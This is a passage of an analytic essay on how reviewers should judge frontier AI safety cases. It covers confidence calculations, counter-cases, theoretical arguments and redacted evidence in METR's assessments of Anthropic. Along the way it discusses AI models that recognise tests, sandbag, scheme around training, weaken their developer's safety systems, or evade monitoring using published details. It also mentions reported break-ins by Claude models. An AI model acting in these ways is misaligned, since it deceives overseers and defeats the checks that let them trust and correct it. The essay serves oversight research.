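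The result can never be lower than x, the expert's doubt. Buhl and colleagues' example of a safety objective was a yearly probability below one in ten million. Meeting it this way would require more than 99.99999% confidence in the argument, and nobody should be that confident in an argument about a frontier model.

The bound is often much too pessimistic, because a flaw in the argument rarely makes disaster certain. In the example with a claimed risk of 1 in a million and a 1% chance of a flaw, the bound is about 1%. When the reviewer could say that the risk after a flaw would be 1%, the result was about 1 in 10,000. Evidence about what happens if the argument fails therefore lowers the risk estimate by a factor of 100 here. A developer might provide it by showing that a separate safeguard would limit the damage. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative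 Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, expect such cases to keep relying on expert judgement, since much of the uncertainty comes from what people don't know about the system.

### A trial on the cyber template

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies these calculations to the part of the cyber template that deals with new kinds of attack. The researchers turned the developer's promise of monitoring into a detailed plan. The developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new AI-enabled attack, in three stages:

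1. Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
2. Staff revise the safety case within five days.
3. The company takes the model offline within one more day.

Each of the three stages needs evidence and a supporting condition, for instance that a drill of the shutdown procedure resembled a real emergency. The seventh element is that the stages follow each other without delay. For illustration, the researchers gave the seven elements confidences of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gives an overall confidence of 17%. The doubts (100% minus each confidence) add up to 150%, so the sum of doubts gives a minimum confidence of zero.

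The researchers then calculated that 95% confidence in this small fragment would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven elements. A full safety case has many more elements, and 95% may be far too low for a catastrophic risk. The elements also include predictions about people, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable product. The researchers concluded that such high confidence would be very hard to reach.

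Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the example and noted that each stage depends on the one before it. Because the estimates for the later stages already assume that the earlier ones succeeded, multiplying them is exactly right, and the low total isn't just a result of assuming independence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries using a panel of language models to get real numbers for such a calculation. The researchers set up 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The panel stopped when the spread of its answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds.

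On 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes people already knew, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. Good calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, since someone who always forecast the average rate at which the events happen would also be well calibrated.

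The panel then assessed eight defeaters listed in the cyber template. It gave seven of them a probability between 62% and 73%. These included attackers having better training data than the testers (73%) and developers having a reason not to shut a model down (67%). The panel gave only 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around the extra training used to test it.

Ten repeats of the whole process gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, as expected from copies of one model. The figures can't usefully be combined into a total. If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 1 in 3,700. The researchers expected a developer to deal with most of the defeaters before finishing a case, so the figures apply to a draft case.

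### The dispute over confidence figures

Most engineers who review safety cases professionally seem to distrust such calculations. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

Graydon and Holloway give good reasons for that distrust in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Working at NASA, they looked for cases in which each of 12 published methods would give an absurd answer. They found such cases for nine methods and had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three.

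Graydon and Holloway tested a method that combined the evidence on 21 hazards. When they replaced the good evidence on one hazard with almost entirely unfavourable evidence, the support for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the support fell to 0.08. The method had hidden a serious problem in the first version, and its result depended on how the hazards were grouped.

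Another method started with 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete and gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, confidence in safety rose to 90.0%. When they lowered confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety was still 86.4%. Someone who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should not be that confident that the system is safe.

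Graydon and Holloway argued that anyone proposing a method must show that it works, and that a plausible worked example isn't enough. Only two of the 12 methods had any other support, which came from an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that nobody could justify relying on any of these methods to decide whether to use a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these absurd results come from applying numbers to bad arguments. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound: each claim must follow from the ones below it, and the evidence must be good enough to accept those lower claims as true. They also look for defeaters and require either an answer to each or a demonstration that the remaining risk is negligible. They calculate confidence only after these checks. The review would stop at the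 first stage if the evidence on a hazard were almost entirely unfavourable, or if the list of hazards were almost certainly incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby earlier proposed multiplying confidences or adding doubts throughout a case. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because the resulting confidence is always very low and hardly reflects the structure of the argument. They now choose a formula for each step according to how its claims relate to each other.

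Putting soundness first is clearly right, and it deals with the extreme examples. It helps less when a reviewer accepts a claim but isn't sure of it. Somebody has to decide how much confidence is enough to treat a claim as true, and a claim that barely passes, like the one at 60% among the 20 above, can still have little effect on an average. The reply also doesn't meet Graydon and Holloway's main demand, because Bloomfield and Rushby offer no trial showing that reviewers who use the new method reach better decisions.

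Graydon and Holloway suggest that such trials could check whether different people get similar figures from the same argument, whether different good arguments about one system get similar figures, and whether systems with low figures have more accidents. The last test is impractical for catastrophes, but AI developers could run it on smaller claims. For example, they could record their confidence that a monitor will catch a certain kind of misbehaviour, and later count how often such claims turned out to be false.

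### What numbers are good for

Leaving numbers out is also risky. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they also mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about how the seals would behave in the cold. Reviewers need numbers to show where they disagree, but they should not use a total to dismiss a specific objection.

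Comparisons within one case are more trustworthy than its total confidence. In the seven-day example, resolving the doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about whether executives would shut the model down would raise it only to 20%. The inputs are invented, so none of the three totals means much. But if the reviewer tries other plausible inputs and detection still matters more, the developer should work on detection first.

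Assigning probabilities can also reveal a hidden weakness in an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby built a small belief network for a program that had passed its tests, using probabilities they said were "plucked from the air". In the network, an incorrect program would still pass 33% of the time and a correct one about 99% of the time, so passing had a likelihood ratio of only 3. This was mostly because of the oracle, which nobody had checked. A good oracle is more likely when the specification is easy to test against, and requiring such a specification cut the 33% to 13% and raised the ratio to about 7.5. The real figures would be different, but the exercise showed that the original argument had assumed the oracle was good.

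A rough calculation can show that a developer is claiming too much. If a case has 20 independent steps, all necessary, and the developer claims 99.9% confidence in the conclusion, the steps need an average confidence of about 99.995%. A reviewer can see that nobody has justified that much confidence, even without knowing the true figure for any step.

The reviewer can also calculate the result under several assumptions and see whether the decision changes. If the risk is acceptable when two arguments are independent but unacceptable when they share half their doubt, the reviewer should next look for shared causes of doubt. If the risk is unacceptable either way, more work on that question would not change the decision.

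According to slides from the safety consultancy NCC Group (2024), such calculations are meant to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". Under this approach, the evaluator gives the verdict in a written statement, based on the case and other relevant documents. A reviewer who includes a total in that statement should give it as a range, name the assumption that affects it most, and list any unanswered defeater separately so that a high number elsewhere doesn't hide it.

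## When an argument should outweigh the tests

Even when a model passes every test, there may be a plausible argument that the results are misleading. Running the same tests again won't settle the question, so the reviewer has to decide whether the argument is strong enough to outweigh the results.

### Doubts and reassurances

A developer who claims that a model is safe has to show that no route leads to severe harm. A critic who finds one credible route can therefore undo the claim, even if it has survived many other objections.

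Suppose good test results have raised a reviewer's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 95%. A critic then argues that the model behaved well only because it recognised every test. If the critic is right, the tests were worthless and confidence should return to 50%. A reviewer who gives the critic a 20% chance of being right should now be 86% confident (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%). Now suppose the developer had instead offered an argument that would prove the model safe, also with a 20% chance of being right. Confidence would rise only from 95% to 96%. The critic's argument changes the reviewer's confidence nine times as much as the developer's, even though both are equally likely to be right.

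Much of the difference comes from the starting point. Developers write safety cases to claim high confidence in safety, and high confidence can fall much further than it can rise. By contrast, a reviewer who was already almost sure that a model was dangerous would learn little from another reason to think so.

The wording of the claim matters too. DeepMind used the word "cannot", so the CrowdStrike outage was enough to contradict its claim. The outage would hardly have counted against the same claim with "rarely" instead. A developer can make a claim harder to contradict by weakening it, but the weaker claim may not support the higher-level claim that depends on it.

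Refuting a claim of safety doesn't establish that the system is dangerous. CrowdStrike's mistake doesn't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would sabotage anything. But the developer has the burden of proof, so the safety case fails whether or not the system is dangerous. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies this rule strictly, so that nobody can accept the remaining risk while a case has unmitigated defeaters.

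Taken literally, that rule would let anyone block any model by inventing doubts faster than the developer could answer them. So a defeater should block a release only if it describes a specific way the claim could be false and there is some reason to think this is happening or could easily happen.

### Building the case that a system is unsafe

Reviewers can look for defeaters one at a time, or they can build a counter-case, which is the best argument they can make that the system is unsafe or that the safety case fails. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case did both. Each of the six first read the paper alone and wrote down their concerns, which made it harder for one person's opinion to steer the group. They brainstormed routes to severe harm and worked out four in detail. Then they developed their three most promising objections into structured arguments:

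- DeepMind's tests cannot support its claim. The tests observe behaviour on particular tasks, but the claim is about the absence of dangerous abilities inside the model. The doubts about deliberate underperformance and the undefined system count here too.
- DeepMind relies on human oversight without saying what that oversight consists of. People under time pressure tend to trust automated systems too much, and a model's outputs can manipulate them.
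- DeepMind offers assurance only about the product. Aviation, car-making, nuclear power and medical devices also require assurance about the development process and the organisation.

All three conclude only that DeepMind hasn't justified its claim, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm. The reviewers' work on routes to harm comes closer to that second conclusion. In what they call a precursor pathway, a model weakens its developer's safety systems, or staff come to rely on it too heavily, and a later model exploits the weakness. A safety case that covers one model for a few months could easily miss this route, because a different model causes the damage later.

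Clymer and colleagues earlier recommended that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are a good reason not to cite risk cases as established practice, but a weaker reason to avoid counter-cases, which respond to a particular safety case rather than replace it.

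A reviewer told to find fault will probably find some, so a counter-case needs scrutiny as well. The developer should be able to reply, and the reviewers should withdraw any objection that the reply answers. DeepMind's reviewers had little opportunity for such an exchange. Their whole review took about four person-months, which seems a small amount of work for a decision about a frontier model.

### A forecast that went further than the measurements

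Arguments can also overrule measurements when a developer judges its own models. Anthropic stated that it had met a threshold in its safety policy in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November as it prepared to sell shares to the public (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this judgment on the general pace of its progress and its expectations for future models, not on "what we have observed from current models."

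Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold for AI that automates research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, provided that automated research is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely.

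Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, which together make a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain.

The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a system card (a document describing a model and its test results) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic said it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

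It made sense to include expectations in the rule because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for the benchmark will act late. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. The measurements were also close to the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration in progress. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, but a forecast of even slightly faster progress would have put it over.

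A forecast needs less support to justify adding precautions than to justify removing them. Suppose unnecessary precautions do 1 unit of harm and adopting precautions too late does 20. Acting on a forecast is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 5% chance of being right. If the measurements had shown a clear doubling, Anthropic would have needed a far more reliable forecast of a slowdown to dismiss them. Anthropic had also favored caution in August, when it raised its misalignment rating because it had become less certain.

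The statement may have served Anthropic's interests, since a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks and investors may like to hear that progress is speeding up. Anthropic also didn't name the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects. The filing justifies taking precautions, but it gives outsiders little help in predicting when the acceleration will come.

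### What tests of an opaque model cannot support

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that behavioural tests alone cannot support a high-stakes decision to deploy a "black box", a system whose inner workings nobody understands. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adopts this position in its first counter-case.

DeepMind's reviewers judged whether the stakes were high using a method from the car industry, which considers how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and how easily someone could still bring the situation under control. DeepMind was considering severe harm, and exposure could be high if the model worked across Google's products. The reviewers were unsure whether oversight could control the model. They concluded that the decision required the most rigorous kind of support.

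The position is persuasive for rare and hidden failures, since no feasible number of tests could reveal them. It is less persuasive for harmful mistakes that a model often makes in ordinary use, because testers can find those without understanding how the model works. Bloomfield and Rushby also claim only that tests aren't enough *on their own*, which doesn't imply that an argument could do without them.

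Feakins and colleagues suggest that the rest of the support could come from the way safety engineers handle hazards. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then make it less likely or less severe, and finally record who accepts the risk that remains. For a model that might help someone make a chemical weapon, the developer would start by removing dangerous material from the training data. Since nobody can remove all of it, the developer would also train the model to refuse such requests and add further safeguards for requests that still get through. The developer would record what it did at each stage and why.

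Feakins and colleagues think leaving out this history undermines the reason for having AI safety cases. Researchers recommend safety cases because other industries have used them successfully. If AI developers use the name without the methods, that success is no evidence that their documents will work. The objection applies equally to AI safety cases based on tests and those based on reasoning.

They also disagree with a suggestion that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture are relevant only to weak models. They think that the more capable a model is, the more its safety may depend on the organisation around it. This seems right for misconduct that tests can't easily detect, because a careful organisation is more likely to notice it in another way. But a good safety culture is hard to measure, and a developer can easily exaggerate it.

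### Doubts about safety cases and about abstract arguments

Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers will ever produce high-assurance safety cases for very powerful models, which would have to show that the risk of catastrophe is extremely low. A developer would need to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments and rule out aims that the model would have strong reason to conceal. Suppose the best evidence still left a 2% chance of such aims, and the acceptable risk was 0.1%. The developer's safeguards would then have to prevent harm in at least 95% of the cases where the aims existed. That would be hard to demonstrate, because researchers can't easily create realistic examples to practise on.

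These researchers also expect that a company without an adequate safety case would release its model anyway if its competitors were going ahead. They would prefer developers to look for evidence that could reveal danger, or to find out which safeguards work best. A test that can only reassure is worth little if a bad result wouldn't change anyone's decision. Regulation could prove their forecast about companies wrong. Even if it is right, a review can still influence how a company releases a model and which safeguards it adds.

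Other critics distrust abstract arguments about AI in general. They point out that many arguments for catastrophe rest on the premise that advanced AI will be unlike anything before it. Proponents can use this premise to dismiss every comparison with the past. They can reply that AI will be more intelligent than the other dangerous technologies people have controlled, and that enough intelligence will find a way around any bottleneck. The critics add that sweeping theories about society have a poor record of prediction, and that historians still disagree about the causes of events for which they have full archives.

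This is a good objection to any argument that no observation could weaken. But relying only on precedent also has problems. The fact that electricity and the internet didn't automate all intellectual work is weak evidence about a technology whose makers are trying to do so. And when no past case is close, choosing a comparison itself takes abstract reasoning.

Reviewers can use a simple rule to identify an argument that is immune to evidence. A reviewer's confidence before a test must equal the average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the model is equally likely to pass or fail a test for it. If a pass would raise the 30% to 45%, a failure must lower it to 15%. Someone who says that a pass shows the ability, and that a failure shows the model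 is hiding it, breaks this rule. They can treat a failure as weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, but they can't treat both results as evidence that the model has it.

Arguments about extinction can also outweigh every other consideration, because if the harm seems unlimited, even a negligible probability of it would rule out every model. To deal with this problem, Feakins and colleagues recommend a principle from British safety regulation, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The developer keeps reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Applying this principle to extinction still takes judgement, but it gives both sides something more useful to argue about than unlimited harm.

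### A trial on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make one of the best-known theoretical arguments about AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anybody built it with current techniques. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues used the book to see how their method for assessing a decision-maker's understanding would work under extreme uncertainty. They only sketched the analysis and didn't try to establish whether the book is right.

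They divided the argument into four claims, all of which must be true:

1. Current techniques can produce superintelligence.
2. The resulting system would not be aligned with human survival.
3. It would overpower human oversight.
4. The first lethal failure would be final, with no usable warning.

Suppose a reader gives each claim a 70% probability, assuming the ones before it are true. The probability that all four are true is then 24%. The reader should reject the book's title as a prediction but could hardly call the technology safe. A warning that is probably wrong can still deserve a great deal of weight, which is rarely true of a reassurance. Refuting one of the four claims also wouldn't show that AI is safe, since Barrett and colleagues note that the book's framing leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker systems, such as those involving human malice.

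The book recommends an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues found that this recommendation also depends on a treaty being the best way to avert the catastrophe and on countries needing to agree to it now. They thought Yudkowsky and Soares had argued for these two claims much less fully than for the danger itself, a gap readers could miss if they were concentrating on whether the danger is real.

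The team also looked for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough to help, as when physicists treat a surface as frictionless. One candidate was that AI capability grows with computing power and data. The team accepted this for the past, but marked it as doubtful all the way to superintelligence. They more readily accepted as true enough the idea that people should treat AIs trained by trial and reward as seeking power, although this is close to what opponents of the book dispute. Because the conclusion depends heavily on this simplification, it probably needs stronger support than the sketch gave it.

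When nobody can measure the system, Barrett and colleagues say, people can still tie an argument to fact, but they have to use different facts. They distinguish four situations:

| What people can observe | What can tie the argument to fact | What reviewers can check |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists and people can test it thoroughly | Measurements and operating experience | Whether the answer is right |
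| The system exists, but nobody can test everything it might do | Tests within limits, similar systems, well-established theories for going beyond the tests | Part of the answer |
| The system doesn't exist yet, but others like it do | Earlier systems, tests of components, established engineering practice | Whether the argument is reasonable given precedent |
| Nothing like the system has existed | Analogies, how often comparable changes have gone badly, theory | The reasoning, and how experts came to agree on it |

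Today's frontier models belong in the second row. Anthropic's forecast about its next models seems to belong in the third row, because Anthropic can extrapolate from earlier models. Barrett and colleagues put superintelligence in the fourth row.

Even there, some of the evidence comes from experiments. One study cited in support of the book's argument found that trained agents can pursue the wrong goal when their surroundings change. This gives the claim about misaligned goals an observed example, but the agents were narrow systems, and researchers dispute whether the result extends to large language models. A reviewer should give the experiment some weight and then ask how many more steps the argument needs to reach its conclusion.

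Barrett and colleagues also recommend changing the decision so that less depends on theory. A developer can build a system in stages or deploy it gradually, learning from each stage before going further. This is a good way to respond to a theoretical warning that nobody can yet confirm or refute, provided that no early stage could do irreversible harm.

### How a persuasive document replaced the search for hazards

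Better arguments don't help if the people making them have stopped looking for danger. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In the Nimrod Review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct near one of the tanks. The danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades. The safety case was meant to identify it, and engineers could have found it by examining the aircraft and its drawings.

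Haddon-Cave found that many who worked on the safety case assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years. The contractor left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but the work still ended in assurances that the aircraft was safe. The simple argument that fuel can leak and a hot duct can ignite it should have outweighed three decades of successful flying, but the people responsible let that experience discourage them from looking for the argument.

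Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this kind of mistake. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommends that they try to show it is unsafe. DeepMind's external reviewers followed this advice, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes this approach as a powerful way to counter the authors' confirmation bias.

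Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the related complaint that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the complaint about documents written at the end, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson's complaint, because people can collect evidence selectively from the start.

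Barrett and colleagues use the term "pathological coherence" for a safety case that is coherent only because its writers left out what didn't fit. They suggest asking whether the writers excluded awkward facts, played down dissent, or narrowed the definition of the system until the problem lay outside it. Writers may also admit a doubt in one section and ignore it in the conclusion, as happened with the Nimrod's open hazards.

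The person who approves the system can also be tested. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers defend the case without help from AI, respond to a convincing but flawed argument, or imagine that the decision has proved unsafe six months later and explain what they misjudged. The team hasn't yet tried these exercises on real decision-makers, so nobody knows how well they work. They seem most useful for cases drafted by AI, which can read smoothly even if nobody at the company understands them.

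### When a theoretical argument earns weight

A reviewer can reasonably let a theoretical argument count against favourable tests, or fill a gap that tests can't cover, to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- It describes a mechanism, step by step, in enough detail for someone to find the weakest step.
- Its important steps rest on facts that people can check, even if those facts come from simpler or earlier systems.
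- Its author says what observation would weaken it, and lowers their confidence when that observation arrives.
- It states its simplifications and explains where they would stop being true enough.
- Capable people with a reason to refute it have tried, and the author has answered their objections.
- The same kind of reasoning has made successful predictions about things that people could soon check.
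- The action it supports is in proportion to its strength. A modest argument can justify another test or a slower release, but a reassurance that replaces testing has to be much stronger.

Few arguments about frontier AI will meet all seven conditions, so the conditions are more useful for comparing arguments than for passing or failing them. For example, the argument that a model may fail a test on purpose describes a mechanism, and evaluators have seen models recognise tests and change their behaviour as a result. The argument can also be checked, because it would be weaker if extra training on examples of success barely raised the model's scores. It deserves enough weight to discount a clean test record until someone has done that check.

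A reviewer should give much less weight to the more extreme argument that a sufficiently capable model would hide its abilities so well that no check could reveal them. This may be true of some future system, but the argument applies equally to every model that has failed a test, so a reviewer can't use it to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

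## Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders often can't see the material they would need to check an argument or a test result. The developer usually decides what they see, and usually wants to release the model. For both reasons, a reassuring result should count for less, even if nobody has been dishonest.

Suppose a developer runs a good test, which 95% of safe models would pass and only 5% of unsafe ones. A pass then takes a reviewer from even odds to 95% confidence that the model is safe. But suppose the reviewer sees only a one-line summary of the result. Staff might have scored unclear cases generously, dropped a batch of runs they thought were faulty, or tried several versions of the test and described the best one. Let u be the chance that the summary would have been reassuring whatever the test showed. Then:

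chance of a reassuring summary if the model is unsafe = 0.05 + 0.95 × u

If u is 10%, this comes to 14.5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 6.6, and the reviewer ends at 87%. If u is 20%, the ratio is 4 and the reviewer ends at 80%. Improving the test has a limited effect, because even a perfect test can't raise the ratio above 1/u, which is 10 when u is 10%, but letting the reviewer open the records reduces u.

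When readers can't check a result, they should trust it less if it suits the author and more if it doesn't. For example, Anthropic had little reason to disclose the four break-ins by Claude models if they hadn't happened, so readers can accept that disclosure without seeing the transcripts. Anthropic also reported that a wider search found nothing else as serious. That finding suits the company, so readers should discount it until someone outside the company has checked the search.

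### What reviewers have been able to see

The six reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case worked from the published paper, with about four person-months for the review and little contact with DeepMind. They could test the reasoning and read the cited sources, but they couldn't learn from the paper how closely Google oversees its own AI agents, and much of the case depended on that oversight.

METR has usually had more access to Anthropic's evidence. For its review of the 2025 pilot report, METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other non-public material. A reviewer who sees both drafts can judge whether the redacted passages would change a reader's mind.

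A report can also be hard to check even when nothing in it is redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR caught the miscounted survey answer but did not review whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave out the underlying evidence.

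In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

A veto can matter even if the developer never uses it, since reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid one. It also lets a developer commission several reviews and publish only a favorable one. Suppose a reviewer would approve 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so that an approval has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the developer quietly hires three such reviewers, who judge independently, at least one would approve 99% of safe models and 49% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio of a single published approval then falls to about 2. Readers therefore need to know how many reviews the developer commissioned.

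The terms of access for outside evaluators are changing. Abdullahi (2026) reported the new arrangement in mid-October in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work under the older terms and expect different ones in future.

### METR's assessment of research acceleration

In November 2026, METR published a much deeper investigation, this one into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. That work came to roughly six and a half person-months, not vastly more than the DeepMind reviewers spent, so the two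 reviews differed more in access than in effort.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, the units in which developers measure model usage, and spent most of them on data analysis. METR also depends on developers for future access, which could discourage harsh findings. In this case, it published the unwelcome finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

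Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for evidence. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models. It could therefore analyse Anthropic's measurements but not repeat them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence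 it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions a more serious problem. If the evidence were a single clear measurement, readers would mainly have to trust METR to report it correctly. Here they also have to trust METR's judgement, and according to Brinsa, METR itself thought they had to do so "much more than would be ideal."

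The redactions affect METR's conclusions unevenly:

| Conclusion | What readers can examine |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | An analysis of benchmark scores, which gives 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% | METR's judgement, with the main reasons redacted |
| No observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration | METR's judgement, with the analysis of bottlenecks redacted |

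Even the first row is uncertain. Its 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. But readers can see these alternatives and argue about them. For the second row, Ajeya Cotra (2026) confirms in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. She works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted report, so she was in much the same position as any other reader. Mowshowitz regrets the missing analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for predicting what comes next.

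A reviewer who has only the public version should therefore give the first conclusion considerably more weight than the other two. That conclusion may be enough for some decisions. Anthropic's threshold, for example, requires only that automated research be a *plausible* cause of the doubling, which a reader can accept without the redacted evidence. A forecast of how fast models will improve next year would need much more of that evidence.

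Access also changed what METR could find. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still make that argument.

### The public and private versions of the August report

In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR also read, was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

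The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but equally consistent with an estimate of 1.2. Readers couldn't tell from it that Anthropic was close to the threshold, which mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attached consequences to crossing it. METR, which had calculated 1.97 from the private report's figures, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and this seems right. When a developer says a result is below a threshold, a reviewer should ask for the estimate and its range, and should assume the result may be close to the threshold until the developer provides them.

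### Publishing evidence before verifying claims

In September 2026, a few weeks before METR finished this work, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that the field was moving too quickly to "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Methods for measuring the risk are also unsettled. An auditor who verified today's claims would therefore establish very little. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can.

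She expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they seldom learn about in private because sharing details with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from faster progress, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. They would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could interpret the evidence themselves and would notice if a company had hired a friendly evaluator.

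Cotra's employer carries out investigations of the kind she recommends, so she has some interest in the conclusion, but her reasoning is all public and readers can assess it without relying on her. Her argument is strong on vague claims but less convincing as a reason to postpone safety cases, because a structured case can show which evidence is missing. Barrett and colleagues followed the argument to DeepMind's premise about human oversight and found that DeepMind had almost nothing to support it. Evidence collected without a claim in mind might never have exposed that gap.

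The main objection to publishing is commercial. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If so, publishing the details could increase the danger METR was trying to measure. A similar objection, on security grounds, applies to publishing the details of monitoring, since an attacker could use them to avoid detection, as could a later model trained on them.

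Cotra accepts that confidentiality and limited staff rule out complete openness. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

The commercial objection is much stronger for some evidence than for other evidence. Details of how AI speeds up research would help competitors build more capable models, while details of how a company tests for deception would mostly help them build safer ones, which is the first benefit on Cotra's list. A developer that redacts both on commercial grounds should have to explain why it redacted the details of its deception tests. It could also show the evidence it withholds from the public to a second reviewer or a government body, which would at least reveal whether two teams drew the same conclusion from it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress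 obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary.

### What law and policy require

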